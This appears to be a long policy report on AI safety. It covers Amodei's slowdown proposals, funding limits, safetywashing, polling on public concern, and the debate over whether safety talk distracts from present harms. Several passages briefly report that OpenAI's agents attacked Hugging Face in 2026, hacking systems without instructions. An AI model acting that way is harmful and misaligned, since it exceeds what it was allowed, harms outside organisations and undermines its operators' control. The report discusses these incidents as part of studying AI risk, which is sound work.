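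*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei and Altman both called for slower development in September. Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Third, the democracies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify it. Amodei said Anthropic would take the first step whatever its competitors did.

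He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. But he opposes a full pause, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks delay itself does harm, as when his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Amodei's November essay also outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working within the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to control the pace of development. He suggested a speed limit under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, which he described as experimental and which might be lengthened. The Straits Times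 saw the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

Fourteen days is very little compared with the year or two he hopes for. Even if Anthropic trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, and its researchers could keep working with the older models during them. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

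The delay is some evidence against the strictest version of the market failure argument, since a company did slow down alone. But the delay was short, and Amodei still wants laws that would bind everyone. Those laws may be slow to come. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Whether money is still the scarce input

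One objection to more funding is that the field has run out of good ways to spend it. Grantmakers and experienced supervisors are already in short supply. If each new project needs an experienced leader and every such leader already has a job, another $100 million will mostly raise salaries.

Higher salaries do attract people, however. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to pay enough to compete for the best candidates, and to budget more for computing power, which they can buy without first finding a supervisor. It also thinks many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good by starting safety projects, and has launched a programme to fund them. It still turns down some good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones. So money can slowly relieve the shortage of people, but the next billion dollars will probably achieve less than the previous billion.

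The objection about staff shortages applies much less to the AI companies. They already employ thousands of skilled engineers and own the chips, and could move some of both to safety within weeks. OpenAI's Superalignment team had enough people but was short of computing power. A shortage of staff at small non-profits is no reason for a company with 200 safety staff not to add more.

### Safety research that also improves products

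Some safety research makes AI more capable or easier to sell, which may bring dangerous systems sooner. The usual example is learning from human feedback. In a 2022 study, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with this technique to those of a model more than a hundred times its size trained without it. Later that year OpenAI used the technique in ChatGPT, which set off much of the current AI race.

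Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could tackle harder alignment problems, and that the commercial effect was modest because others would soon have found a way to make language models useful. This is plausible, because the idea was fairly simple and the demand was enormous. But Christiano was judging his own work, and nobody can observe how AI would have developed after 2017 without it.

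The objection is a good reason to choose projects carefully, but it has little force against tests for dangerous capabilities, security against theft, or methods for catching a model that is working against its operators. Companies also have the most reason to pay for safety work that improves their products, so donors can usually leave that work to them.

### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary capability gains or public relations as progress on safety. Richard Ren and colleagues tested for it in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024). They scored dozens of models on standard tests of general capability and checked how closely those scores tracked the models' scores on safety tests. Many of the safety scores rose with general capability, including those on a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, where a model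 can do better simply by knowing more. A company could improve its result on such a test by training a larger model and then report the improvement as safety research.

Because of the correlation, a funder can't tell from such a test whether safety research has added anything. The researchers recommend tests on which a model doesn't improve just by becoming more capable. The correlation doesn't prove that anyone intended to mislead, and a model that knows more may be safer in some respects.

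If much of what is called safety work is safetywashing, then real safety work receives even less than the totals suggest. For example, if half the money in the field goes to work that would have happened anyway for commercial reasons, the true R is half as large, and in the logarithmic model an extra dollar for real safety work is worth twice as much. Funders can realize this gain only if they can tell the two kinds of work apart. If they can't, half of the extra dollar also goes to work that would have happened anyway, and the gain disappears.

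### Safety teams as cover for racing

Some critics think safety teams at AI companies do harm by making the companies look responsible. A reputation for safety can attract idealistic engineers, who then help build more powerful models, and it may persuade politicians that the industry can regulate itself.

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point to the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development on its own if necessary. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers had different motives and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

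Anthropic defends its strategy by arguing that other companies would build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful company at the front can lead the others to adopt better practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz sees this as the strategy's main weakness. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its own safety standards are far too low.

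The strength of this objection depends on what would happen without the safety teams. If they closed and the companies carried on as before, the world would lose research, tests and potential whistleblowers and gain nothing. If the companies then found it harder to recruit, or governments regulated them sooner, the loss might be worth it. There is little evidence either way. OpenAI's experience in 2024 suggests that a company can lose many of its safety researchers and still grow quickly, which favours keeping the teams. The objection is still a good reason for funders to support researchers and evaluators who don't depend on the companies for their pay.

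### AI as a normal technology

A more fundamental objection is that advanced AI doesn't need a special safety effort on this scale. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society greatly, but over decades, because businesses, professions and laws adapt slowly to a new method even after it works in a laboratory. That would give ordinary institutions time to respond. They regard a catastrophe from misaligned AI as the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

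Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that making models safe is the best way to spend money, and prefer to make society more resilient. A model that writes a persuasive email doesn't have the information to tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but email filters, checks by banks and trained staff can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits hospitals and courts better than it fits AI companies. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, without approval from a professional body or regulator. The growing use of models in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face both began inside companies, before slow adoption could limit them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack was a security failure, which companies can fix with familiar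 methods such as better isolation and monitoring. That may be true of that incident, but companies would still have to pay for these measures, and most definitions would count both as AI safety.

Even on the normal-technology view, some of this work needs more money. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend public funding for research on AI's risks, and better monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails. They would spend less of the budget on controlling a future superintelligence and more on regulators, security staff and incident reporting. Someone who accepts their view could reject the case for a huge increase in alignment research and still think governments spend too little on the risks of AI.

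## How much the public worries about AI safety compared with other AI risks

Most Americans say they worry about AI, and in September 2026 nearly three-quarters said they were concerned that it could threaten human survival. But more of them see a high risk of hacking or job losses than of extinction, and in early summer only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues.

### Concern and salience

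Concern is the worry people report when a pollster asks them about a risk. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind, or sways a vote, unprompted. Someone may sincerely say that an asteroid strike worries them and then not think about asteroids for a year.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but nearly all of them, 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two issues.

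About 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue. That is about a third of the 6% who ranked AI that highly, so people who prioritise AI seem hardly more likely than other voters to expect extinction. Rounding makes this comparison very approximate, but many of the voters who prioritise AI probably do so for reasons other than extinction.

Voters who can choose only two issues may care about extinction from AI and still leave it out. They may choose the cost of living because their rent is due this month, or they may not see what any politician could do about extinction.

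### How the wording changes the answer

Four polls in 2026 asked Americans about the end of humanity, and the share who gave worried answers ranged from 27% to 73%. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. Its question, quoted in Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In reply, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

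The other two polls asked about a list of risks. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers a survey, conducted with The Washington Post and Ipsos, that asked 2,545 adults between October 9 and 13 about possible consequences of the growth of AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers a survey that asked 2,177 adult citizens about technology in general from February 18 to March 1, 2026.

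| What people said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% | YouGov, February to March |
| There is a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% | ABC News, October |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain, May to June |

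A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% could honestly give all of these answers: that they are very concerned about it, that it isn't a high risk and that extinction is unlikely. "Could potentially threaten" is also much weaker than "will cause". YouGov's question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, and still drew far less concern than Quinnipiac's question about AI alone. The wording probably explains much of that difference, but YouGov also asked half a year earlier.

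The answer options also matter. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. According to Roser, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option, that they felt both equally. The ABC poll asked whether AI was good or bad for society and reported no middle group, and 42% said it was good. Someone who saw only Pew's 9% might conclude that hardly any Americans like AI. Pew also swaps the order of the first two options between respondents so that neither gains from appearing first.

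Polls on the pace of AI are more consistent, though they show the same effect. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly and 33% thought the pace was right. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put those shares at 63% and 19%, with 16% not sure. Unsure respondents may therefore tend to choose "about right" when a poll doesn't offer "not sure" as an option.

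From September 24 to 28, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast, 8% too slowly and a quarter about right. The result is almost the same as Pew's in February, even though the survey took place during the public argument over whether AI companies should slow down. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). These polls used different samples and answer options, so the differences between their results don't show a trend.

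Support for caution looks even stronger when the alternative is speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters favored careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. When Quinnipiac gave people four options in September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

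How pollsters recruit people also affects the results. Pew, AP-NORC and Ipsos recruit their panels at random, while YouGov draws its samples from people who sign up and then weights them to match the population. Roser leaves out all polls that rely on sign-ups because they can go badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked its own panel the same question, 3% did. Large gaps within YouGov's results, such as the one between worry about misinformation and worry about extinction, are probably safe to use, but a difference of a few points between YouGov and Pew means little.

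### Extinction compared with other risks

The fairest comparisons come from polls that ask about several risks in the same way. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI's impact over the next 10 years would be positive or negative in 13 areas. It asked 1,330 adults about some areas in February and March, and 1,320 adults about others in June and July. The figures in the table can be compared within a column but not across a row.

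| Risk | "High risk" (ABC News) | Expect a negative impact (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Concerned about technology's effect (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 33% | – | 41% |
| AI hacking secure systems | 73% | – | – |
| Jobs | 65% | 58% | – |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% | – | – |
| Economic inequality | 54% | – | – |
| Privacy | – | 69% | 83% |
| Children | – | 61% | 79% |
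| Misinformation | – | 51% | 84% |
| Environment | – | 48% | – |
| Household utility costs | – | 38% | – |
| New data centres | about two-thirds opposed | 61% opposed locally | – |

Extinction comes last in both columns where it appears, but a third of adults still saw a high risk of it. About as many (34%) saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

The extinction row also understates public worry about AI safety, because most definitions of the field include misuse. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The risk that most people rated as high in the ABC poll was AI hacking secure computer systems. A criminal might direct such an attack, or an agent might carry it out without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026.

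Safety also ranks higher when pollsters ask what the government should do. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. But respondents don't have to give anything up to endorse a priority in a survey, and they can call every item on a list very important.

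People rank their worries differently when they must pick only one. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February 2026, 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. In Annenberg's survey, far more people expected harm to jobs than to utility bills. One reason for the difference is that a quarter of Annenberg's respondents had no opinion on utility costs, and a question about people's biggest concern may not offer that option.

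People also tend to fear job losses more for the country than for themselves. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* (2026) reports that 70% of respondents in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Only 30% feared for their own jobs, up from 21%. Annenberg found that 29% of adults worried about losing work or hours. The share was 44% among people aged 30 to 49 and 8% among those over 65, most of whom don't work.

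Democrats now worry more than Republicans on most of these questions. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll for The Economist on September 18 to 21. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", which may have widened the gap, although these polls can't show whether it did.

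### Surveys outside the United States

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew compared.

People outside America also give AI low priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

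When asked about particular harms, 60% of the survey's respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Based on various polls, Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% too. So asking people whether they are concerned barely distinguishes their worry about AI's effect on relationships from their worry about losing control of it.

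Europeans appear more relaxed than Americans about AI at work. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 European Union survey in which over 60% viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively, though 84% wanted careful management to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent. They suggest that stronger labour protections may explain some of the difference. All these surveys predate the incidents and warnings of 2026.

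### What moved opinion in 2026

Asking the same question before and after an event is the best way to find out whether it changed opinion. Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. However, a few pollsters repeated their questions during 2026.

Most of the rise in general unease about AI came before June 2025. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI went from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The last increase is small enough to be chance, and the 2021 question was worded slightly differently.

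Opinion shifted most clearly on data centres. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new ones in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while support fell from 21% to 14%. A change in who answered can't explain this, because more than nine in ten of the people in the first survey also took part in the second. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error.

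Many people appear to object to data centres for reasons unrelated to AI itself. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026), 65% of people in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed a data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use. Annenberg found a lower figure at about the same time, probably because its poll offered a middle option, which 30% chose. People who oppose a data centre because of its water use may have no view on whether AI systems could escape human control.

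It is harder to tell how the incidents with AI agents affected public opinion. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in the summer, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Quinnipiac presented its September results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", but that doesn't show that the warnings caused the 73%. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. The warnings don't seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on daily life, though this question didn't measure fears of catastrophe.

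Pew found more change in opinion in a survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people than before thought AI was moving too fast. The share who expected AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years also rose sharply, with young adults driving the increase. The September warnings may have added to the concern about pace, since the timing fits. But those warnings were about losing control of AI, so they are unlikely to explain the new worries about schools. Fights over data centres and students' use of chatbots are more obvious explanations for the worries about the environment and schools.

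### AI in the midterm elections

AI was newly prominent in the November 2026 US congressional elections. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These three issues do not include extinction, and all are harms that a voter might notice at home.

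Neither party had much of an advantage on AI before the election. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. In November, the publication Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That is consistent with an early-summer poll in which 6% of voters ranked AI as a top issue, though the September warnings came between that poll and the vote.

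Some commentators expect AI's importance to voters to rise suddenly. In a conversation about The Argument's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that this would take a crisis, and Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it. Jain also pointed out that voters opposed bans on automation in most industries but did not oppose them in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

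The poll can't test these inferences. The difference between industries may reflect what people have already seen AI do, or older attitudes to factory jobs. An analogy with abortion also assumes voters would know whom to blame. Jain said it was too early to know the political implications, and that anyone who claims to know them "is lying, honestly".

### Searches and news coverage

Searches are a rough measure of how much an issue is on people's minds, because people make them without being prompted by a pollster. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low up to the autumn of 2025, even after the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Searches about those cases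 rose steeply, and searches for regulation rose with them.

This suggests that a few personal stories prompted more people to search for information than years of expert warnings did. But such search figures usually show a term's popularity relative to other terms, so a flat line can still represent many people. Someone frightened by an interview with Geoffrey Hinton might also search for his name, or for "superintelligence", and never type "AI extinction". The data also end before the incidents of 2026.

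There seems to be no comparable series on how news coverage in 2026 was divided among safety, jobs, energy and misinformation. A partial substitute is Annenberg's polling on how much people had heard, read or seen about AI. In February and March, 78% said at least a moderate amount, compared with 76% in June and July. Opposition to data centres therefore grew without a general increase in how much people reported hearing about AI.

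### Which warnings make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages about AI might move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, a person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message scored well if people often chose it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

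Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers explain this with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The test didn't measure any of these mechanisms, so it supports the ranking much better than the explanation.

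The method forces a choice between messages, so one theme has to come last even if all six would make people act. It also measures only what people find compelling in a survey, and nobody in the study had to sign or send anything. With just three messages per theme, a single message can change a theme's result. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real pulled down the average, and without it the theme scored about zero. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a reason for political action and thought it was up to them to retrain.

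Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and their paper openly aims to mobilise the public. They have an interest in finding that a better campaign would succeed. On the other hand, they take extinction risk seriously themselves, so their finding that it persuades people least is more credible than it would be from someone who dismisses the risk. (Whether extinction warnings also reduce concern about present harms is a separate question, which other researchers have tested in experiments.)

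The 2026 polls partly match the study. Extinction ranked last among the five risks ABC reported, well behind jobs. Children's online safety ranked near the top of Annenberg's list. Midterm candidates also focused on jobs and children, perhaps because their own pollsters had found similar concerns.

Quinnipiac's 73% fits less well with the claim that people avoid the subject of extinction, since most respondents said it concerned them. It doesn't contradict the ranking, because a warning can worry people without making them want to act. However, the ranking may be less reliable since the incidents of 2026. When Seismic ran its test, loss of control was abstract to most people. Less than a year later, AI agents had attacked a real company, and by the study's reasoning a vivid, recent example should make a danger easier to believe. Only repeating the test could show whether the attack had that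 effect. A new version would also need messages about electricity bills and data centres, which were not among the six themes in 2025.

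## Does attention to AI safety draw attention away from present harms?

There is little evidence that attention to AI safety has reduced attention to the harms AI already causes. In experiments, people who read warnings about extinction were generally as worried about bias, misinformation and job losses as people who had not. AI ethics has also kept its share of conference papers while safety research has grown. The evidence on funding and policy is more limited, and it includes a few cases where safety may have drawn attention away from other concerns.

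### The distraction argument

The argument is older than ChatGPT. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

This question became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They wrote that it "is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and listed three present harms: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media spreads prejudice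 and makes public information less reliable, and power becomes concentrated among a few people.

They also objected to talk of "powerful digital minds", because it shifts responsibility from the companies that build AI to the machines. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and be accountable for their products' output. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought its hype overshadowed them.

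The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argued that talk of doom could do harm in two ways. Countries that see AI as all-powerful will race to develop it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Critics have repeated the argument since the warnings of 2026. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In an interview for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Timnit Gebru accused the companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules meant to restrain them. She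 thinks existing laws should already hold them liable.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns these complaints into a formal argument. The first premise is that discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

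For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the increase and the worry about existential risk. They also point out that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter set off much of the dispute.

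Part of their reply is now out of date. They found limited evidence that companies framed public discussion around future risks, but in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI did so by calling for slower development. The critics therefore have a stronger case about who leads the discussion than they did in early 2025, but they still need to show that present harms lost attention as a result.

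Attention to AI safety could have drawn attention away from present harms in public opinion, in research and its funding, or in policy, and each needs its own evidence. In all three, the test is whether present harms get less attention than they would have if people had talked less about catastrophe. Attention to present harms can grow while losing share of a growing total, and it can also grow less than it otherwise would have.

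### Effects on public opinion

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments, which barred repeat participants, included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The items were based on real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

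Participants in February then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. This suggests people had taken in what they read, so inattention can't explain the weak effects on their other answers.

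The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment to ask | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, whereas distraction would cause decreases. But running many tests will produce some striking results by chance, and after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, only the February increase was clearly significant.

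The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Judging by its reported significance level, the June result roughly rules out a fall of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. It may matter that each person rated one randomly chosen immediate harm in May but rated all of them in June.

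In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, much as they do in opinion polls. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising given that existential harms include human extinction. Many people may not take the extinction scenario literally, or a ten-point scale may be too limited to show how much worse extinction would be than other very bad outcomes.

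These experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines once, so they can't show what years of coverage do. A small effect could build up with repetition, or people could get used to the warnings and ignore them. The people in the control group had also lived through 2023, when extinction warnings were all over the news, so the idea was not new to them.

The rating scales are a bigger limitation, because participants did not have to choose between risks and could give every one a ten. The distraction argument is about limited resources, such as front-page space or parliamentary committee time. An editor who runs five stories about extinction may have to drop five about biased welfare software, and the dropped stories can't raise readers' concern. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines themselves, so they could not measure this displacement. Hoes was suitably careful in the University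 of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker but supports the same conclusion. An analysis from late 2023 compared Google searches before and after that spring's warnings about extinction. Searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations were mostly at least as common afterwards. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search, which its author acknowledged is unlikely.

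The autumn of 2026 was another rough test. Warnings about losing control of AI were unusually prominent that September, yet Pew's October survey found that more people than before also expected AI to harm schools and the environment. Nobody can say how those worries would have developed without the warnings.

### Separation between the two research fields

Safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent share for ethics was 68.2%.

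Links between the safety and ethics camps, where a link means that two people have written a paper together, make up 26.5% of safety's links and 31.8% of ethics's. If there were 100 of these links, safety would have about 377 links in total, 277 of them internal, and ethics would have about 314, 214 of them internal. Counting the shared links once gives 591 links, of which 491 (83.1%) are internal. If researchers chose co-authors without regard to camp, about 290 of the 591 links would cross between the camps instead of 100.

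This calculation has no category for the many authors who do both kinds of work. Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each to one group, so the real separation may be smaller.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the connections as fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps, and removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminates those routes. However, when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still sat on 52.9% of the routes, so most of this dependence on a few people reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general.

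None of this is evidence of displacement. Heart specialists and dentists rarely write papers together, but that doesn't mean heart research takes money from dental research, and groups that collaborate closely may still compete for the same grants. Showing displacement would require evidence that ethics research shrank or slowed because safety research grew, or that researchers and grants moved from ethics to safety.

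Silva's count of papers at ten conferences is more relevant. Ethics kept roughly the same share of papers from 2020 to 2025 while safety's share grew, so safety's gains must have come mainly from other kinds of machine learning research. The number of ethics papers rose because the conferences were growing quickly. A defender of the distraction argument could reply that ethics should have gained share too, since hundreds of millions of people began using AI in those years. That may be right, but the count can't show that safety kept ethics from growing its share.

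### How often the fields discuss each other

AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other's work. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They had each paper scored from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously it discusses the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combines the concerns of both fields). They counted a score of 3 or 4 as high.

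| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengaged papers made up 95.4% of the total (19 papers without full text were not scored). Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics and six from safety. Some ethics papers argued that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, while others argued that talk of future threats hides harm already done. Open hostility is very rare in the research, so the public quarrel between the camps is a poor guide to it.

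AI ethics and AI safety still have much in common. Researchers in both fields want to explain why a model gives a particular output, though ethics researchers tend to want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant could use, while safety researchers want one that helps them monitor and control the model. Both groups complain that benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to, and both worry about weak governance, secrecy about training data, malicious use, and systems that behave differently when conditions change.

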